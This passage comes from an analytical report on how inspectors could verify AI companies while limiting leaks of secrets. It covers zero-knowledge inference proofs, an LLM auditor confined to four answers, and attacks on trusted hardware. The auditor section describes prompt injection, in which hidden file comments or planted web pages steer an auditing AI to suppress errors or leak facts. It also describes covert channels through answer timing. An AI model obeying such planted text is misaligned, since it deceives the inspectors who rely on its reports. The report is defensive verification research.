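true for every X. Suppose the table holds 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the secret values are 1, 1 and 3. With counts of 0, 2, 0 and 1, both sides equal 2/(X + 1) + 1/(X + 3). A secret value of 5 would add 1/(X + 5) to the left side, and no counts could match it. The prover commits to the values and counts, and the verifier tests the equation at one random X. To check a function, the table lists pairs of inputs and outputs.

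### Speed and cost

zkLLM was an early system specialized for language models. In 2024 it could prove a complete run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights.

| | zkLLM | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion weights | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion in use for each token |
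| Time to make a proof | 1 to 15 minutes, depending on the model | about 3.7 minutes for a batch of 24 |
| Size of a proof | under 200 kilobytes | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check a proof | 1 to 3 seconds | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Cryptographic basis | discrete logarithms | hash functions |

FlashProve ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, with 24 processor cores and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory. It proved about 110 tokens a second in batches of 24 requests, but only 17 a second when handling one request at a time. According to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only previous system to succeed with Maverick needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, more than 5,000 times as long as FlashProve.

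Much of the gain comes from Maverick's design, which divides the model's work among specialized sub-networks, so the prover's work depends on the 17 billion weights in use, not all 400 billion. FlashProve also makes its proofs after the answers are complete, so it can process all of an answer's tokens together.

Proving still took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The comparison is approximate because the proofs covered a version of Maverick with 4-bit weights and the ordinary runs used 8-bit numbers.

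Proofs take so much computation that no host would prove every answer, but an inspector would need proofs for only a sample. One H100 could prove a daily sample of 3,200 requests, the sample size in Cankaya's example of exact recomputation, in about eight hours if each request had 1,024 tokens. The host would have to commit to all its questions and answers before the inspector picked the sample. Otherwise it could use the approved model for the sampled questions and a banned one for the rest.

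Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress". It accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, roughly 750 words, but AI agents often process far longer texts. A batch of 64 requests was slightly faster than one of 24 but ran unreliably on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

### What the inspector still learns

The verifier has to know which calculation it is checking, which usually means knowing the architecture. Sun and colleagues assume that the architecture is public and only the weights are secret. Anthropic's secrecy claim for FlashProve also concerns the weights, and Maverick's architecture was already public. If a host's architecture is unpublished, an ordinary proof of this kind would protect the trillions of bits in the weights but reveal the 80 bits in the architecture.

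The verifier also sees the question and the answer. This is harmless when the verifier is the user who asked the question, but an inspector would be reading other people's conversations. If some came from an air force planning office, she would learn about military use directly. In principle, the host could commit to the text too, instead of revealing it, and prove only that an approved model produced the committed answer from the committed question. The proof would then have to cover the commitment as well as the model, and any rule about the content would need its own proof.

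Anyone can check a FlashProve proof, so an inspector could pass on an embarrassing answer with evidence that the host's model produced it. A record of the color-blind inspector's test in the earlier example would not be evidence to anyone else, because she and the host could have made it up together.

The number and timing of commitments and proofs can reveal information about the host's models and workload. A new commitment shows that the weights have changed, so a series of them reveals how often the host updates its model. If the armed forces use a specially trained version, a second commitment may reveal that it exists. The number of proofs shows how much work the host is declaring, and their arrival times may show when it is busy. The host can hide some of this by sending a fixed number of proofs on a fixed schedule, and by renewing all its commitments each month whether or not the weights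 have changed.

### Hiding the architecture

In 2025 cryptographers extended these proofs to also hide the architecture of networks that process images. The host commits to a secret description of the network along with its weights, then proves that this network gives the stated answer. It also has to prove that the description is a valid network, because a cheating host could otherwise commit to wiring that produces the answer it wants.

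The inspector still learns roughly how large the calculation is, since that affects the size of the proof and the work of checking it. The host can obscure the size by adding dummy steps. If possible sizes span a factor of about a thousand, or ten doublings, and every host rounds up to the next power of two, the inspector learns only which of ten sizes applies, or at most 3.3 bits. If every host rounded up to the largest size instead, she would learn nothing about scale, but the proof for the smallest model could take about a thousand times as much computation.

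If an agreement limits the size of models, the parties may intend to disclose approximate scale. The rest of the architecture could then stay secret, but the method would also have to work for leading language models, which are much larger than image networks.

### The mathematics and its assumptions

A host that relies on zero-knowledge proofs needs separate guarantees that the mathematics is right, that the software implements it correctly, and that the machine running the software leaks no other information. A trial would have to test each guarantee in a different way.

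FlashProve has unusually strong evidence for its mathematics. Its developers used Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, to state and prove the main properties. These include *soundness*, which protects the inspector by ensuring that a false claim will almost certainly fail, and zero knowledge, which protects the host. Experts still have to read the Lean statements to confirm that they cover everything the host wants to hide.

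These guarantees also depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions. zkLLM and *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) both assume that the discrete logarithm problem is too hard to solve, but a large quantum computer could solve it. FlashProve relies on hash functions, which Anthropic expects to withstand quantum computers.

If a cryptographic assumption fails, it may compromise only the reliability of the proofs or only the secrecy of the weights. The commitments in zkLLM are compatible with every possible set of weights, so solving discrete logarithms would let a host forge proofs but would not reveal the weights from the commitments. A hash-based commitment protects the weights only while the hash function conceals its input. A flaw that allows forgery mainly threatens proofs made after someone finds it, but a flaw in secrecy also exposes every old proof that an inspector has kept.

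On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found flaws in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the affected algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They wrote that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

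The statement does not mention zero-knowledge proofs, and NIST's standards cover encryption and digital signatures, not proofs of computation. The statement therefore gives no basis for calling either FlashProve or zkLLM broken or safe. A design meant to resist quantum computers may still be vulnerable to new mathematics. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did not affect any production system.

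### The software

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve exists in three versions: the paper, the Lean protocol and the code that runs. Anthropic does not promise that the three match. It supplies a fast verifier in C++ and a slow one in Lean, and the two agreed on every test proof. The prover is not formally verified. Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system, and the company acknowledges that Claude's choices can be hard to audit.

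This leaves the host less protected than the inspector. A good verifier rejects false claims whatever the prover does, but it cannot detect whether a valid proof also leaks secrets. Suppose, in a simplified system, a prover hides a secret weight w by answering each random question c with c·w + r, where r is a random number that should be used only once. The weight is 13, and a bug makes the prover use r = 40 twice. Its replies to the questions 2 and 5 are 66 and 105, which a verifier would accept because both are correct. But the questions differ by 3 and the replies by 39, so anyone who notices that r was repeated can divide 39 by 3 to get the weight.

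An attacker could also leak the weights deliberately. If the inspector's government altered the prover, it could make the prover encode the weights in its "random" numbers, and the proofs might still pass every check. The daily sample of 3,200 proofs would total about 60 gigabytes, nearly the size of a 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits per weight, so the counting bound gives the host almost no protection against this attack.

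The host could reduce this risk by running two independently written provers from the same secret random seed and comparing their proofs bit by bit. It could also keep the proofs on site. Checking a proof takes about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor, so a small computer in a sealed room could check the whole sample and release only a single pass-or-fail result. The room would hold the proofs but not the weights, and the inspector would have no old proofs to attack if an assumption later failed.

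A trial could test for accidental leaks by using two sets of weights that give the same answer to the same question. For each of 1,000 proofs, the testers would toss a coin to choose a set and make a fresh commitment to it. A red team would then guess which set they had used. Committing to Maverick takes 39 minutes, so a small model would be more practical. If nothing leaks, the team should be right about 50% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. A score of 60% would mean a min-entropy leakage of about 0.26 bits per proof.

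The number of proofs made from each commitment also needs testing. One FlashProve commitment covers up to about 16 million requests. The limit probably exists because each hash-based proof typically reveals a few entries of a scrambled copy of the weights, and the random numbers that protect that copy can hide only so many entries. At 3,200 proofs a day, a commitment would last almost 14 years, but a host that proved every answer at a busy facility would use it up quickly.

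### The machine

Even a perfect prover runs on a chip whose power draw and radio emissions an eavesdropper could record. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as answering, so the eavesdropper has far longer to record the chip working on the secret weights. The time a proof takes may also depend on the data. Maverick uses different sub-networks for different words, so a prover that loads only some of the weights might finish sooner for some texts than for others.

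The host can limit these leaks more easily than during ordinary inference, because it can make the proofs hours later, in a shielded room far from any inspector, and release them at fixed times. The Lean theorems do not cover the hardware, so the red team in a trial should still be able to record whatever a real inspector could, including when each proof arrives.

### Computation that nobody declares

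Anthropic suggests that regulators could use such proofs to confirm that hardware is serving inference, but a proof alone can't do this. It shows that a committed model produced a certain answer, but not which chip ran the model or what the other chips in the building were doing. All 3,200 daily proofs would be valid even if a host with 10,000 chips made them on one chip, served its declared customers with a few hundred more, and trained a forbidden model on the rest.

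FlashProve also covers only inference, while many proposed agreements are mainly about training. At FlashProve's speed, a single H100 would need about 2,900 years to prove inference on ten trillion tokens, and training on them would take about three times as much computation. Inspectors could ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen training steps, but this would work only for runs that the host had declared.

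Inspectors would still have to count chips, meter power, tap network cables and visit buildings to find undeclared work, and each of these can leak secrets that the proof was meant to protect. For example, a power meter might reveal a model's architecture even if the proof hides it. Generating proofs would also give a cheating host a new explanation for heavy GPU use. An inspector could compare the hours the host claims to have spent on proofs with the number of proofs received, but the host could say that its prover was slow, and checking that might mean examining the machines.

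## Software auditors with a fixed list of answers

A zero-knowledge proof works only for a statement that someone can write as an exact calculation. Inspectors will also have questions that do not fit this form, such as whether a company's training code matches the description it gave a regulator, or whether its logs show that staff ran the safety tests they reported. Answering these questions requires reading private files, and a human inspector will remember what was in them.

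In *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), a language model reads the files in place of the inspector. The model can open any file the host provides, but it may send the inspector only one of four answers: True, False, Unsure or Error.

### How an audit works

The system consists of three programs. The host's program hands out files and the inspector's program asks questions. The third program, the auditor, sits between them in protected hardware, which should prevent even the owner of the machine from seeing or changing what it does. An audit has six steps:

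1. The host sets limits for the session, for example 40 questions, with at most 50 file requests or searches for each.
2. The host hashes every file and gives the auditor the list of hashes, which commits it to those files.
3. The inspector's program sends a question, such as whether the code includes automated tests.
4. The auditor lists, searches and reads files until it reaches an answer. If a file doesn't match its hash, the audit stops.
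5. A simple filter, separate from the language model, blocks any reply that isn't one of the four answers.
6. The inspector receives the answer with a signed certificate, and her program uses it to choose the next question.

The host and the auditor also keep a running hash of everything they exchange:

new hash = hash(previous hash, latest request, latest reply)

Each hash depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can change or delete an entry without detection. At the end, the auditor writes a full log of its reasoning and the files it read. It encrypts the log so that only the host can open it, for instance to defend itself in court.

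### The experiments

Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer science papers, treating their public code as private. The inspector's program had the paper but could learn about the code only through the auditor. The program had to decide whether the code did what the paper described, and whether there was good evidence that the paper's results came from that code. Three more questions concerned only the code: whether it was complete and tested, how polished it was, and whether its cryptography was correct.

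The program found that the code matched the paper in 18 of 21 cases and that it probably produced the results in 19. Rowstron checked the exceptions and judged the program's answers to be correct. One codebase, for example, lacked the changes to the Linux operating system that its paper described. When Rowstron gave the program a randomly chosen wrong paper, it returned "no" to both questions every time.

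The answers about the code alone were less stable. They shouldn't depend on which paper the inspector has, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed between the two runs. In a real inspection, an answer that changes by chance could lead to a false accusation, and the host might have to disclose more to clear itself.

Rowstron also checked the answers with a coding tool that had full access to the code and the correct papers. Its results matched every answer to the first two questions and differed from 11 of the other 63. This is only modest support, because the tool used the same Google model as the auditor and could have made the same mistakes.

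The test computer had no protected hardware, so Rowstron simulated it for all of these audits. The auditor also sent the contents of files over the internet to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which an AI company that competes with Google would be unlikely to accept. In another version, a smaller open model runs entirely inside the protected hardware, but Rowstron reports results only for the Gemini version. Rowstron expects providers to offer their best models in protected hardware soon, which would remove the need to choose between privacy and a more capable model.

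### Eighty bits per session

By the counting bound, a choice among four answers reveals at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80. Rowstron argues that this makes it infeasible to extract model weights or a 256-bit key. That is clearly right for the weights of a large model, but for the key it is right only within one session. An inspector could use yes-or-no questions to learn the key one bit at a time and have all of it after seven sessions. The design limits the questions in a session but not the number of sessions, so the host would also need a limit on total leakage over the whole agreement.

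The twenty-choice architecture in the earlier example also takes eighty bits to describe. Ordinary yes-or-no questions would reveal only half of that information in one session. But the inspector could tell the auditor to reply True if the model uses one of the first four options for a certain choice, False for the next four, Unsure for the next four and Error for the last four. The auditor might refuse, but the filter would not block any of these replies.

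She may not need this trick if she asks her questions in a good order. Suppose most companies build similar models, so for each of the twenty choices she is 90% sure which of the sixteen options the host uses. She first asks, for each choice, whether the host uses the expected option. On average, two of the twenty answers are no, and for each of those she needs at most four more yes-or-no questions to find the right option among the other fifteen. If the choices are independent, 40 questions are enough to learn the entire architecture 99% of the time.

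Making the inspector submit all her questions in advance would help a little, because she wouldn't know which choices needed follow-up. She could still learn a lot by asking about carefully selected combinations of choices, but those questions would look strange to a host that read them first. Rowstron suggests, as an easy extension, letting the host approve each question.

Each answer is more useful to an inspector who already knows something about the system. Rowstron also had the system audit its own code, with a draft of the paper as the inspector's guide. From eight answers, or at most 16 bits, the inspector's program confirmed the three-part design, the running hash, the search tool, the limit on questions and both kinds of output. In an earlier version, it correctly found that the code did not yet contain the limits described in the draft. An inspector with a leaked description of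 a secret model could confirm the description in the same way.

Seven of the 21 honest audits, those with the correct paper, needed more than 40 questions. The longest took 54, which would raise the limit to 108 bits if one session covered the whole audit.

The 80-bit figure also leaves out two things the inspector can observe. One is how long each answer takes. In the self-audit, simple questions took between 16 and 126 seconds, and an inspector could write a question that sends the auditor on a long search only if a secret condition holds. If she can time each reply to the nearest second within an hour, as in the earlier example, 40 replies could reveal about 550 bits. Rowstron suggests making every reply take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this. Forty questions would then take more than 13 hours. Rowstron also expects random network delays to blur the timing, but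 they would do little to hide a difference of several minutes.

The inspector's other source of information is the encrypted log, because she receives a copy. Its size may show roughly how much the auditor read. If the host's key leaks, she can also read the contents of every file the auditor opened. The host could avoid this by keeping the log and giving her only its hash.

Rowstron used the program Tamarin to prove that the inspector can never obtain the files themselves. This kind of proof treats the files as a single item that an attacker either has or doesn't have. It rules out theft through forged messages or stolen identities, but it doesn't cover facts that an inspector infers from the answers.

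The paper does not measure how much a determined inspector could learn. One question in the self-audit was whether the code showed a serious attempt to extract information. The system found a script for such an attempt but rated it low quality, partly because the script did not appear to look for specific secrets or canaries. Rowstron does not report what the script recovered.

### Instructions hidden in the files

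Language models sometimes follow instructions in the text they read, a weakness that attackers exploit through *prompt injection*. A cheating host could add a code comment instructing the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron accepts that the auditor can't avoid such text, because it has to read the files it audits.

The proposed defense relies on the evidence the attack leaves. The host commits to its files before the audit, so it can't adapt the hidden text to the questions. The running hash records that the auditor read the hidden text. The inspector can also ask whether the files contain such instructions. If the host leaves a file out of search results and the auditor later opens it, the auditor can detect the omission and stop the audit.

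This could deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it is a less convincing deterrent between rival states, because the inspector can't read the log without the host's key and no court can force a foreign government to hand over that key. An auditor that has followed one hidden instruction might also follow another to report that it found none. Rowstron reports no experiment with hidden instructions, so there is no evidence on how often they would work.

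Hidden text can harm the host too. Training data often comes from the public web, where the inspector's government can publish text of its own. Suppose it posts a page instructing any auditor to report duplicates in the data only if the job logs mention the armed forces. The inspector then asks whether the data contains duplicates, and the host approves the question because it looks harmless. The answer still reveals at most two bits, but about military use instead of duplicates.

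### What protected hardware guarantees

Engineers call the protected hardware a *trusted execution environment*, or an enclave. It provides the confidential computing mentioned at the start. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a user can send secrets to a machine that someone else owns:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key.
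2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory.
3. The machine hashes each layer of software as it loads and produces a signed report of the hashes.
4. The user compares these hashes with those of software she trusts, ideally by building it herself from public source code. She sends her data only if they match.

This check is called *remote attestation*. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one such system, notes that attestation shows which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct. The host therefore has to examine the auditor's software as well as its hash.

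Mistakes are easy to make even in systems built by large companies. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review that found 28 issues, eight of them severe. In one, the system loaded some settings after computing the hash, so a malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those settings to run harmful code without changing the hash that users check.

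Attestation may also fail to show which machine the user is connected to. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the report to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attacker from showing the user a genuine report while redirecting her data to another machine.

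Physical access to the machine makes further attacks possible. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a small circuit board that interferes with a server's memory and undermines the protections of both Intel and AMD. Its parts cost $159, and an attacker with access to the server can install it in a few minutes. On Intel systems, the team could also forge attestation, so that a machine running malicious software passed as a trusted one.

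*DDRop* followed other attacks through the memory connection in 2025. SecurityWeek reports that keys stolen in one of these attacks can also defeat Nvidia's protections for AI chips. The two main attacks of that year relied on a weakness in how processors encrypt memory, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that fixing it requires new hardware. Intel (2025) considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its protections, and AMD likewise assumes that whoever holds the machine will not attack it physically.

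This may be a reasonable assumption for an ordinary cloud customer. *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centers are harder to attack this way, but in an inspection between rivals, the guards may work for one of the parties.

If the machine is in the host's building, the host could attack it to read the inspector's questions or forge the answers. This is mainly a danger to the inspector, because the host would learn nothing new about its own files. If the machine is in a data center in the inspector's country, a single successful attack could expose every file the auditor opens, bypassing the 80-bit limit. Rowstron proposes running the auditor on a commercial cloud service such as Microsoft's or Amazon's. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement among the ways an attacker could reach such machines. A host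 would therefore prefer to keep the machine in its own building, but the inspector would then have less reason to trust the answers. The sealed evaluation room avoids this dilemma because each side brings its own computers.

Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues note that the guarantee fails if the manufacturer and the machine's owner work together. A Chinese host using an American chip would have good reason to worry about this. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification that relies on features built into AI chips.

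Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a stronger kind of protected hardware. They would seal each AI chip in a case with a second processor, whose open-source design both sides could examine. The case would erase all its secrets if anyone tampered with it, and it would have to withstand attacks by states. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to be less secure.

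### Confidential evaluations in practice

The 2024 pilot by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined used real protected hardware but only public stand-ins for secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the institute's stand-in was just five rows of data.

Each side also made a mock version of its material for the other to see. A researcher used the mock versions to write the evaluation code, and both sides reviewed and approved it. The model and the questions then went into the enclave over encrypted connections. Only the researcher who started the evaluation received the results, and the enclave shut down.

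This process places no fixed limit on the size of the results. If the approved code had printed the model's weights, the researcher would have received them, so the host's protection depended on reviewers noticing what the code would release. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture. Hiding the architecture was left for future work, as was addressing the risk that the timing of messages between chips could reveal secrets in larger clusters.

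The pilot assessed how much the two sides trusted the system, how easy it was to use and how much bureaucracy it involved. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent moving the data, running the code and returning the results.

*Double Blind Evals* describes in more detail the 2026 tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which protected real secrets. AVERI's questions, which no model had ever processed, came from the industry group MLCommons and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute's questions concerned harmful content in a local context. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the main aim was to keep the questions from reaching Google and being used to train a model.

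The system also lets each side hide parts of its code. A tool checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. But Google's inference code used some proprietary functions that the team could not replace in time, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without a full check. Google also owned the data center and ran the service that verified the attestation. These gaps put AVERI's questions at greater risk than they put Google's weights, which stayed on Google's own cloud.

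AVERI's staff received the model's responses and assessed them themselves, which gave them far more information than a fixed list of answers would allow. A thousand responses of 300 tokens each, at up to 17 bits per token, could carry about five million bits. This may not matter much for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, since paying customers can also see its responses. But responses from an unreleased or military model could reveal abilities that nobody outside the host knows about.

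According to the 2026 report, which gives no scores for the model, legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing power.

*Agentic Witnessing* and both sets of evaluations were designed to prevent leakage, but none of them published a measurement of it:

| | *Agentic Witnessing* | 2024 pilot | 2026 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's material | Public code, treated as private | GPT-2, a public model | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's secret weights |
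| Protected hardware | Simulated | Real | Real |
| What the other side received | One of four answers per question | Results of the approved code | The model's responses, in AVERI's test |
| Stated limit on leakage | 80 bits per session | None | None |
| Measured leakage | None published | None published | None published |

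## Broad human access to AI companies

An auditor limited to four answers cannot explain how much AI is speeding up a company's research. Assessing this requires giving access to people who can ask follow-up questions and weigh conflicting evidence. In 2026 Anthropic gave this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models. METR's staff saw a great deal of evidence, and Anthropic then decided how much of it they could publish.

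### What METR saw and what it published

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to studying Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes METR's own list of the data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI. The list also includes training metrics, the computing power used in each area of training, and forecasts for a future model. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

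Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. The assessment discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers.

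| Information | METR | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in benchmark scores | Saw it | Can read it |
| Key intermediate measures | Saw them | Redacted |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Saw them | Redacted |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | Saw them | Redacted |
| Split of computing power between capabilities and safety | Anthropic dropped the planned check | No finding |

The redactions limited what others could learn from METR, but not what METR itself learned. This suited Anthropic, because METR does not build competing models. When rival states inspect each other, the inspector works for the competitor, so any secrets the inspector sees have leaked before redaction begins. Panda (2026) notes in *Trust, but P(verify)* that AI thinkers often switch freely between nuclear precedents for checks within a state and those for checks between states. METR's assessment is evidence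 about checks within a state.

Anthropic's sharing of forecasts with METR also shows that an agreement must define intended disclosure separately for each audience. Anthropic meant METR to see the forecasts, but not competitors to see them. Competitors can learn a little from the redactions, since METR's list of missing topics shows which ones Anthropic considers worth hiding. METR adds that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

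Even an inspector that the host trusts can leak by accident. In August, METR (2026) reported two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key for using public models in March, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near misses. It limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use code names. This reduces the number of people who could leak but does not control what they remember. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this as a conflict of interest, but it also suggests a leakage risk, because an evaluator whom one AI company wants to hire could join a competitor.

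Anthropic has since widened METR's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company's reason was that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety but can show it to evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work on company equipment. A host can log what people open on its own machines, so it can at least keep a record of what they could have learned.

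### The cost of a verdict without evidence

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a public version can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. The public version said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a finding that reached the public only because an outsider had read the private version.

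A committee of Britain's House of Commons also asked to see the unredacted METR assessment. On 4 December, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, citing commercial sensitivity, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), argued in a reply with the same title that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne's distinction is sound, although each extra reader adds to the risk of a leak.

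In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects more generally to relying on an evaluator's private judgment. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims an auditor can cleanly confirm or refute. In warhead verification, a green light on the UK–Norway information barrier can convince people who never see the spectrum, because physicists agree on what the isotope ratio means. By contrast, METR's benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it did the analysis. A verdict without the underlying data protects the host's secrets, but it persuades outsiders only if they already accept the test.

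Redactions were much less of a problem in an earlier METR study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference in subject probably explains much of this. The earlier study was about whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control, while the later one was about how fast a company's research was moving, and evidence of that comes close to showing how to speed research up. Agreements to slow AI development would depend on the same kind of evidence.

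### Whole-lab inspection

In August 2026, AI Frontiers proposed a whole-lab inspection that would put US and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies and data centers. Inspectors could question employees, examine the hardware and read internal messages, worklogs, code and telemetry, but could not change anything. Many companies already record screens and keystrokes and save logs of every experiment, so much of this access would require only new permissions.

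The proposal needs this much access to enforce its rules. One rule would restrict AI systems that do AI research on their own. Inspectors would look at the jobs using the most computing power and decide whether each was meant to make models more capable. Another would limit post-training, the stage in which a company refines a model after its main training run. A company might be allowed to improve its model's medical knowledge, for instance, but not its general ability. Inspectors would have to read the code and data to learn the purpose of the training, because a power meter can show only that a chip is training.

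Such inspectors would routinely see the architecture and much of the training data. The proposal does not list the weights among the things inspectors could read, and a host could grant access to everything on the list while keeping the weights on machines that inspectors cannot log into. An inspector could easily remember the 80-bit architecture, but nobody could memorize the weights.

Software could store far more than a person can remember. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors search a company's records using either the company's own AI agents or trusted outside ones. An agent brought by the inspector could keep a copy of whatever it reads, but using the company's agent would require the inspector to trust a tool built by the company being inspected. The proposal does not include a way for the two sides to resolve this.

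### Counting only the added leakage

The best argument for whole-lab inspection is that it would give away little that rivals cannot already get. AI Frontiers points out that employees change jobs, publish research and share discoveries on company-wide message channels. Governments can bribe or coerce insiders, hack networks and hide spyware in hardware. Rivals can also train their own models on a released model's answers, a practice called distillation that the proposal doesn't mention.

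The measures of leakage can express this. Let X be the secret, Y what the inspector observes and Z what her government already knows. Then

added leakage = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

where H is the average remaining uncertainty. If a rival has reliably learned fifteen of the twenty choices in the 80-bit architecture from former employees, an inspection can add at most 20 bits about it.

But the twenty bits that describe the design choices may be the part that matters. Suppose the rival guesses all twenty choices, and each guess has an independent 80% chance of being right. The rival might fairly claim to know most of the design, but the chance that all twenty guesses are right is only 1.2%. An inspector who reads the code can settle all of them. The inspector also sees the files the company actually uses, while spies' reports can be wrong, out of date or planted.

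An inspection can also reveal more when the inspector has prior knowledge. An inspector who already knows the military's share of a cluster's computation can calculate the size of the military program from the cluster's total. A host that assumes its rivals know nothing would see that total as harmless.

Measuring the baseline, Z, is difficult because the host cannot see a rival's intelligence files, and the rival will not open them and expose its sources. Each substitute has a flaw:

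- The host can count known thefts, but this misses the successful ones.
- It can record how long competitors take to adopt a new technique, but some of them will have discovered it independently.
- It can ask outsiders to reconstruct its secrets from public sources and see how far they get. This gives a real score, but for people without a spy agency's resources.

AI Frontiers does not measure the baseline. Its account of how secrets escape is believable for research ideas, which many employees know and can explain in a few sentences. Anthropic's redactions are some evidence that competitors don't already have the redacted facts, since the company would have little reason to hide facts it thought they had. The redactions aren't conclusive, because a company may hide too much out of caution, and publication would also inform developers that have no spies. White asserts in the letter that the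 information could accelerate others but doesn't say by how much.

The safety of low-leakage designs depends much less on the baseline, meaning what the rival already knows. Two hundred yes-or-no answers can add at most 200 bits, whatever the baseline is. Whole-lab inspection has no such limit, so the case for its safety depends almost entirely on the baseline, which the host can't observe.

### Objections to admitting a rival

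AI Frontiers compares its plan with the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted warheads at each other's bases without seeing the warheads' designs. But an inspector who reads a company's code and worklogs sees the design itself, and the host can't hide it without also hiding what the inspector came to check.

Reading access would also help each country target the other's AI development in a conflict. AI Frontiers itself suggests that if either country withdrew from the arrangement, the other could slow its AI development by sabotaging suppliers, attacking training runs or poisoning data. An inspector who had spent a year with a company's code and telemetry would know where such an attack would do the most damage. Coe and Vaynman's model describes this danger: a host refuses inspectors because openness weakens its position if the deal fails. The country with the better models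 would have more to lose, even if both were nominally equally exposed.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that the harm can grow after the inspection ends, because better AI may extract more from stored records than anyone can today. He also describes a feedback loop. Fear of spying leads a host to restrict access, which leaves doubts about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, which was one of several disputes, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

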